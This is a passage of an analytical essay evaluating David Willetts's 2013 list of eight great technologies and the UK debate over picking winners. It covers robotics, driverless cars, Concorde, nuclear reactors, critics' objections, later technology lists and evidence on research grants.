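The £35 million for centres of excellence was meant to unite a scattered field. The idea came from experts Willetts had gathered at the Royal Academy of Engineering in October 2012. The centres would do basic research, help turn it into products, and connect small firms with large manufacturers. David Lane of the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, an expert in undersea vehicles for the North Sea, then led the group that developed Britain's first robotics strategy. Britain had ageing oil rigs and nuclear power stations to maintain and dismantle, and Willetts thought this gave it a distinctive advantage. This thinking led to the later Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund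 programme on robots for extreme environments.

This is a plausible case of comparative advantage, because a country with many dangerous structures to take apart has a reason to buy the robots as well as design them. But Willetts gave no figures for the programme's results, such as sales, contracts or machines in regular use. The marine robots were also hard to judge in early 2016, when the National Audit Office reported that the new facility for them, which had opened only the year before, had not yet started measuring its performance.

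Driverless vehicles received steadier support than most of the technologies on the list. The government set up a centre for connected and autonomous vehicles in 2015, changed the insurance rules in a 2018 Act, and awarded £81 million to industry partners to develop passenger and freight services. By 2023 there were trials of self-driving trucks at Nissan's Sunderland plant and of delivery vehicles in Milton Keynes, and a drone service carried NHS supplies from Portsmouth to the Isle of Wight. Google's sister company Waymo had many self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets, while Willetts was still waiting to see whether British businesses and customers were ready for them. In 2023, progress on driverless cars had moved abroad, and their early promise in Britain remained unfulfilled.

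The slow roll-out of 5G mobile networks was one obstacle to robotics. Willetts had paired the technology with a plan to move quickly on 5G through a partnership between Vodafone and the Chinese company Huawei, but American security concerns about Huawei then slowed the British roll-out.

### Counting robots

Willetts's figures for robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 workers, do not show how much density rose in Britain, because the earlier one leaves out car making. He gave a figure of 25 in 2013 and 85 in 2023, the latter from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Some of the increase may be real, but car factories use a great many robots, so including them raises the average even if nobody has bought a new machine.

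Comparisons with other countries do not reveal a trend either, because no country except Britain appears in both pamphlets. The 2013 pamphlet compared Britain with Japan (235) and Germany (127). The 2023 pamphlet compared it with Sweden (240), the United States (200), the Netherlands (172), Canada (161) and France (137). But Britain was well behind at both dates, and in 2023 even France had about 60 per cent more robots per worker.

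Demographics may explain part of the gap. Willetts cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that countries whose populations are ageing faster adopt more robots. Britain's demographics had been more favourable, so its companies had less need to automate, and he gave the return of the hand car wash as an example. If this is right, robot density is a poor test of the money spent on robotics research, because better laboratories do not give a company a reason to buy robots when it can easily hire people. The measure also counts only factory robots, so it leaves out most of the machines that Willetts hoped Britain would excel at, such as underwater vehicles.

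Robotics as a whole best fits the label "false dawn". Willetts did not use the label in 2023, but he wrote that the full benefits "are still to come through". He had, however, expected robots to transform the economy and society over twenty years, which runs to 2033.

### What the 2013 texts said about AI and risk

Neither the lecture nor the pamphlet of 2013 contains the words "artificial intelligence", but when Willetts retold the thinking behind the list in 2023, he gave its first item as "AI and big data". He offered this as a rough summary, and it has some basis. The robotics chapter opens with robots "acting independently of human control", which can learn, adapt and take decisions, and the big data chapter is about finding patterns that people have missed. Still, the new wording makes the list look more far-sighted than it was, because Willetts had described much of what AI would do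 without picking it out as a technology to back.

Willetts wrote about robots' independence from human control mainly as an economic opportunity. California's rules would probably still require somebody in the driving seat of a driverless car, which he noted would "inhibit the full benefits", such as sending a car off to park itself. In a single bracketed sentence on ethics, he wrote that Britain's strength in the humanities gave it a strong position on such questions, and that nobody should program a scavenging robot "in an ethical vacuum". He did not discuss what rules a robot should follow or who would be responsible if it hurt someone. He also did not mention privacy when he described the insect-sized surveillance craft under development at Oxford.

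In the chapter on big data, Willetts called it essential to protect confidentiality and anonymity completely, and suggested that Britain follow the example of its census, with careful handling of data backed by law. He regarded patients' trust in the NHS as a national asset. Health records are most useful to researchers when they are detailed and linked to other records, but this also makes patients easier to identify. By 2023 Willetts was complaining that Britain had been slow to free businesses from data protection rules that require them to delete large collections of useful data or forbid them to share it.

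In *Eight great technology debates*, a blog post responding to the pamphlet, Steven Hill asked whether the public supported the eight technologies and whether there were directions people would not want them to take.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the risks and impacts of emerging technologies at the Oxford Martin School, responded to the list in November 2013. He welcomed the choice of energy storage, synthetic biology and regenerative medicine, but mentioned robotics and big data only when listing all eight technologies. He did not discuss the risks of any of them, but the article was short and about economic opportunities, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought.

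## The dispute over picking winners and later judgments of the list

Willetts meant the list as a test case to show that ministers could identify promising technologies and help turn them into successful products. Many people in government believed that ministers could do neither. The doubts went back to two 1950s projects: Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, and the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations.

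### Concorde, the reactors and the Treasury

In his 1977 paper "Two British Errors", David Henderson, an economist who had worked in the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, calculated total losses of £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, at least twelve times what all British universities then spent on research in a year. Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, converts this to about £33 billion in 2023 prices, dozens of times the £600 million of 2012. Henderson blamed the way Whitehall worked. The engineers behind the projects monopolised advice to ministers, departments kept their doubts to themselves, and officials who advised anonymously felt little responsibility for being wrong.

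Kelsey's research in the National Archives supports much of this. In 1965 the government chose the gas-cooled reactor over American designs after an assessment by the Atomic Energy Authority, which had designed the reactor, and the nationalised electricity board. Treasury officials suspected bias but thought they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge it, and the electricity board refused to give the Ministry of Power's scientific advisers the relevant information. *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (Kay, 2002) considers the tender in effect rigged, because a late change to the specifications meant that only a British proposal could easily meet them. The station, Dungeness B, came into service 22 years after construction began, and Britain never exported a reactor of this type.

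Experts were not always to blame. In 1970 officials told Geoffrey Rippon, the new Minister of Technology, that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that scrapping it would save around £150 million, but he told the Cabinet it was too early to judge. Kelsey also rejects Henderson's claim that Whitehall learned nothing, pointing out that it cut both programmes back drastically in the 1970s.

Henderson's figure for the reactors now looks less reliable than his figure for Concorde. He compared them with American light water reactors that Britain might have built instead. On his assumptions, Sizewell B, the one station of that type that Britain did build, should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices. It cost £2 billion, according to the Soft Machines blog post *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*. The post adds that in 2019 the gas-cooled reactors still produced about as much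 electricity as all of Britain's wind power. These figures weaken Henderson's estimate, but they also help the sceptics, because they show how badly even a careful economist could misjudge the cost of a technology.

Free-market critics have also misjudged projects. An Institute of Economic Affairs press release, *2012 Olympics and Crossrail risk repeating the mistakes of Concorde, Nuclear Power*, listed Crossrail, London's new cross-city railway, among the likely failures. Soft Machines reports a former Downing Street adviser's view that Crossrail has turned out to be vital.

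The Treasury concluded from the old failures that the state should fund good research, protect intellectual property and give tax credits for company research, then leave investors to choose the technologies. The argument is serious because nobody can forecast technology reliably, ministers depend on advice from people who gain if a project goes ahead, and stopping a failed project is embarrassing. Private investors also back failures, but running out of money eventually forces them to stop.

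Willetts blamed much of the belief that technology is unknowable on English schooling, which lets people drop mathematics and science at sixteen. He wrote that politicians who would happily offer a view on pensions or the war in Ukraine become anxious when asked about genomics. This schooling may explain the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is wrong. His better argument is that much can be forecast once the basic science is in place.

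He also doubted that horizontal policy is ever neutral. A new railway favours the places it serves, and the Treasury had favoured finance, for example by extending the London Underground's Jubilee line to the new banking district at Canary Wharf. In the 1980s British officials shaped international mobile phone standards in ways that helped Vodafone grow, and Margaret Thatcher persuaded Japanese carmakers to build factories in Britain. These examples show that selective policy can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because an advocate of the policy chose them.

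### Four objections, and how well Willetts answered them

In his 2013 lecture, Willetts raised four objections to his own plan. He readily accepted that governments make mistakes and said some of the eight technologies would turn out to be "clunkers". If the risks had been lower, he said, companies could have taken the decisions without help. He could hope to get some of the technologies right by spreading the money over several.

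This is a good answer as long as somebody stops the failures. Concorde was so expensive partly because the government could not bring itself to cancel it. Kelsey writes that the chance to cancel had passed by the time a new Cabinet policy staff reported on the project in November 1971. Willetts proposed no rule for dropping a technology, and he later complained that ministers had dropped things too readily. A government that backs several technologies needs a way to tell a failure from a slow success, which usually means evaluating the results.

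Another objection was that high-tech industry is too small to matter much. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counts a sector as high-tech only if it spends more than 4 per cent of turnover on research and development, and few do. Willetts replied that technologies spread far beyond the firms that invent them, as information technology had transformed retailing. He was surely right, but this reply is hard to reconcile with his search for comparative advantage. If most of the benefit comes from using a technology, a country can get much of it by buying the technology from abroad, just as British shops did not need computers to be British in order to benefit from them. His reply is at least as good a reason to help firms adopt robots as it is to fund robotics laboratories.

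Willetts partly agreed that established companies could capture the money. But he said that big companies do much of the country's research, that Britain had too few of them at the head of supply chains, and that new technologies would disrupt their business anyway. He also set up leadership councils to plan investment in particular technologies. A Shell executive co-chaired the synthetic biology council, and a former Unilever executive co-chaired the computing council. They were sensible people to ask, but start-ups can rarely spare anyone for such work.

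By 2023 Willetts took this objection more seriously. He wrote that the real danger of intervention was "playing safe and pushing extra resource to the big incumbents". Schemes that require private money early on favour companies that already have some, and a constant supply of new schemes favours companies with staff to keep track of them. He still thought new technologies carried less of this risk than old industries.

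The last fear was that politicians are "always seduced by baubles". Willetts's remedy was to take expert advice and publish it. Publication would have helped in 1970, when Rippon could keep his officials' doubts from the Cabinet, but less in 1965, when the experts themselves were promoting the reactor. Many of the scientists and agencies that Willetts consulted also stood to gain from the money, though they were far less powerful than the Atomic Energy Authority, which had over 41,000 employees in the early 1960s.

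### Backing a technology and backing a firm

Willetts's main defence was that he was backing technologies, not businesses. He said in the lecture that picking winners had notoriously become "losers picking the pockets of tax payers".

One of Willetts's own examples shows why it is useful to distinguish between backing a technology and backing a company. The 2013 pamphlet singled out Green Biologics, which modified microbes to make industrial chemicals. The company raised roughly $100 million in 2015 and closed in 2019 without reaching full industrial production. A government that had invested in it would have lost its money. Synthetic biology carried on, and by 2023 Britain had about half of Europe's start-ups in the field, according to Willetts. He conceded in a shorter article of the same period, *Identifying the technologies that will be key to the UK's future*, that moving from general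 purpose technologies to particular companies is "very difficult".

The distinction between supporting a technology and supporting a firm disappears when only one firm can do the work. Sheffield Forgemasters is the only British maker of advanced steel components for nuclear-powered submarines, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2021. Willetts called such cases "tricky" and thought security concerns were making them more important. There are civilian cases too. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of the machines used in one stage of chipmaking, so a Dutch minister who wanted to support that technology would have to support ASML.

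Competition for foreign investment also makes the distinction less clear, because it leads ministers to court particular companies. Vince Cable, the Business Secretary, flew to the United States to persuade General Motors to invest in its factory at Ellesmere Port, and Willetts courted IBM for the Hartree Centre.

DARPA could fund rival teams to support a technology without betting on one supplier. In the 1980s one of its programme directors funded IBM and Lincoln Laboratory each to develop its own version of a chip technology, and both succeeded. But this requires two teams good enough to compete, and a medium-sized country may have only one.

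### Critics at the time

Some journalists were sceptical from the start. In *David Willetts looks back to the future for economic growth*, published in the Spectator on the day of the lecture, Payne welcomed the ambition but noted that Britain's earlier attempts to drive innovation had brought disappointing returns.

Scientists worried more about the effect on research. *Key technologies missing from industrial strategy*, an article from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, lists the Royal Society among the critics who argued that singling out technologies stifles creativity and may divert money from more worthwhile work. Sir Paul Nurse, the society's president, said in October 2013 that ring-fenced money tends to attract "less creative and effective scientists" who follow the funding, and that the senior people who direct it are sometimes no longer active in research. He preferred to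 leave decisions as close as possible to working researchers.

Nurse was speaking about ring-fencing in general, but Times Higher Education's *Sir Paul Nurse* (2013) connected his remarks with the eight technologies. He also accepted that research close to a useful application might need different treatment. Willetts wanted to fund research at that stage, so their positions were close in principle. In practice, much of the £600 million went on university laboratories and research equipment, where Nurse's warning applies more directly.

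Marcus Gibson, an expert on small technology companies, attacked the list from the opposite side. He told Else (2014), in *Willetts’ eight are not great but ‘nonsense’*, that the strategy was "a programme for the employment of the maximum number of scientists" and that the money should go to ideas closer to market. He called the government's £70 million or more for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, a "total waste of money". Gibson gave no figures for the returns on the eight fields, but he had noticed a real mismatch, since Willetts had justified the list by the "valley of death" between research and the market and then offered mostly laboratories.

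In the same article Joseph Tidd, a technology policy researcher at Sussex University, said that the eight categories took in "virtually every field of research that the UK is currently strong in". He did not think this a fault, because investments with uses in many areas have historically been the best. But a list this broad was unlikely to miss a winner, so ministers deserve little credit for foresight if it included one.

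Polina Bayvel, who led research on optical networks at University College London, called the absence of communications technology and fibre optics a "terrible omission", since big data and the other seven technologies all depend on networks. Willetts told her she had a "fair point" and that the government would "try and sneak in" her technology somewhere. He defended the list by saying that fear of picking winners crippled support for new technology. His answer to Bayvel was good-humoured and probably honest, but it is hard to reconcile with a list based on strict criteria. Ten years later the government made telecommunications one of its five critical technologies, a choice Willetts thought "a bit odd".

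The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, objected to the running costs of new buildings. Its director, Sarah Main, was responding to the auditors' 2016 report on capital spending on science, and did not single out the eight technologies. She said that a habit which "started, spiritually, with graphene" now took 8 per cent of the resource budget to "keep the lights on in new facilities" (CaSE, *NAO takes BIS to task over capital awards for science facilities*, 2016). That left less for research grants, including grants for the scientists who would work in the new buildings. This criticism has the best evidence of any made at the time, and it would apply even if ministers had chosen the right technologies.

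### Willetts's verdict

In 2023 Willetts concluded that the eight were "not a silly list". His worst fear had been that they would fail as the personal jetpack had, but none did. He took this as evidence that governments can identify important technologies, though not perfectly, and that the sceptics were therefore wrong about the first half of his test. He admitted several errors of detail, including underestimating how long self-driving cars and new batteries would take, and concentrating on cells in regenerative medicine when most of the progress was in genes.

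He was less consistent about whether the government had done its part. At the end of the pamphlet's assessment of the eight technologies, he complains that Whitehall "found it quite hard to stick with the list", yet in the conclusion he claims "sustained support". Both statements are partly true, because research funding lasted better after 2015 than help for companies did. But help for companies mattered more to the second half of his test, which was about commercial success.

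The pamphlet gives little evidence on that half. It says that some British start-ups, including some worth over a billion dollars, "would not be around but for this initiative", but it doesn't name any that depended on it. The most promising candidates are in cell and gene therapy, where a Catapult provided clean rooms at Stevenage for young companies to produce cells on a larger scale. Willetts thought this had been crucial to the field's success. However, the Catapult had already opened in London by January 2013, so its founding cannot be credited to the list.

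Willetts was also judging his own work, and he still had interests in several of the fields. He chaired the UK Space Agency, sat on the boards of UKRI and the cyber-security company Darktrace, and co-chaired a small fund that invests in synthetic biology. He disclosed all this, and the posts gave him knowledge that few outsiders had. His admissions of error are more persuasive than his praise, since he had nothing to gain from them.

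Fully independent assessments of the list are hard to find. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies*, published in 2024, reviews a decade of official lists but describes them without measuring their results. Its account of the original eight's successes relies on Willetts's own retrospective. It also says there is "no right or wrong choice" in such exercises, which, if taken literally, would mean that no list could fail Willetts's test.

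### The lists that followed

Later governments produced at least three lists that overlap with the 2013 list. The 2021 Innovation Strategy named seven technology families. The National Security and Investment Act of the same year listed 17 sensitive areas in which companies must notify the government of certain takeovers. In 2023 the new science department chose five critical technologies. The table shows where each of the original eight reappears.

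| 2013 | Innovation Strategy, 2021 | Security law, 2021 | Critical technologies, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | AI, digital and advanced computing | AI; data infrastructure; computing hardware | AI |
| Space | – | Satellite and space technologies | – |
| Robotics | Robotics and smart machines | Advanced robotics | – |
| Synthetic biology and genomics | Engineering biology; bioinformatics and genomics | Synthetic biology | Engineering biology |
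| Regenerative medicine | – | – | – |
| Agri-science | – | – | – |
| Advanced materials | Advanced materials and manufacturing | Advanced materials | – |
| Energy | Energy and environment technologies | Energy | – |

Willetts counted six of his eight technologies in the security law, and the table also shows six. Five reappear in the Innovation Strategy but only two in the 2023 list, whose other three entries were quantum technologies, semiconductors and future telecommunications. The June 2025 industrial strategy chose eight broad sectors. Its plan for digital technologies kept all five technologies from the 2023 list, under slightly different names, and added cyber security.

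The methods became more elaborate. For the Innovation Strategy, officials began with 300 emerging technologies, scored them on measures such as funding and patents, and ranked the leading 25 by research strength and the top 10 by business capability, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. Willetts thought this the most rigorous of the later lists, though he took its alphabetical order as a sign that nobody had worked out how the technologies fitted together. He suspected that the 2023 list had a simpler origin, with three technologies coming from the old business ministry and the other two from the culture ministry, which happened to employ experts in telecoms and semiconductors.

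The overlap shows that official opinion about important technologies was fairly stable until 2021, but not that the original choices succeeded. The academy found that the main criteria hardly changed over the decade, so similar answers are to be expected. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because public funding was one of four equally weighted measures in the 2021 ranking of research strength. A field could score better in 2021 just because it had received money in 2013.

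The security law is weaker evidence still, because it lists areas where a foreign takeover might be dangerous, and Britain could need to protect a technology that had never earned the country any money. Conversely, regenerative medicine appears on none of the later lists, yet Willetts credited it with some of the most striking commercial successes of the eight.

### Roper's study of research grants

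Willetts turned to Stephen Roper of Warwick Business School for evidence that public support produces growth. Vanino, Becker and Roper (2017) examined all the projects that the research councils supported between 2004 and 2016, together with business data on about 10,000 firms. They matched participating firms with similar non-participants and compared their growth. The participants' turnover and employment grew 5.8 to 6.0 per cent faster in the three years after a project, and 22.5 to 28.0 per cent faster over six years. Willetts quoted 6 and 28 per cent, the top of each range.

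*R&D grants found to significantly boost growth and create jobs*, an article in the trade magazine New Electronics, took the results as a sign that "picking of winners" might work at a national level, but they do not show that. The study compares firms that took part in public research with firms that did not, whatever the field. A test of the list would compare the eight technologies with others that the government might have chosen. Peer review selects most research council projects, so the results fit the Treasury's horizontal policy of funding good research at least as well as they fit Willetts's.

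The dates also rule out a test of the list, because a study published in 2017 can measure six years of growth only for projects from 2011 or earlier, before the list existed. The firms studied were usually partners that contributed cash or help in kind to a research team, whereas most of the £600 million paid for buildings and equipment. Matching accounts for differences between firms that researchers can measure, but a firm that seeks out university scientists may also be more ambitious and might have grown faster anyway.

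*Knowledge to money* (Vanino, Roper and Becker, 2019), the later journal version of the study, found stronger effects in research-intensive industries and among smaller and less productive firms. That supports Willetts's worry about money flowing to big incumbents. Roper also wrote that such funding is "not a miracle cure for low productivity".

An evaluation of the Biomedical Catalyst comes closer to the evidence Willetts needed. This fund, which began before the list, gives grants to take medical ideas from the laboratory towards the market. Two of its grants paid for early clinical studies at Oxford of a technology later used in Covid vaccines. According to Willetts, the evaluators estimated in 2019 that the fund's grants to businesses had produced £4.72 of benefit for every £1 spent. That is decent evidence that the third pillar can work in medicine, where Britain was already strong.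 Willetts cited no comparable figure for robotics or big data.
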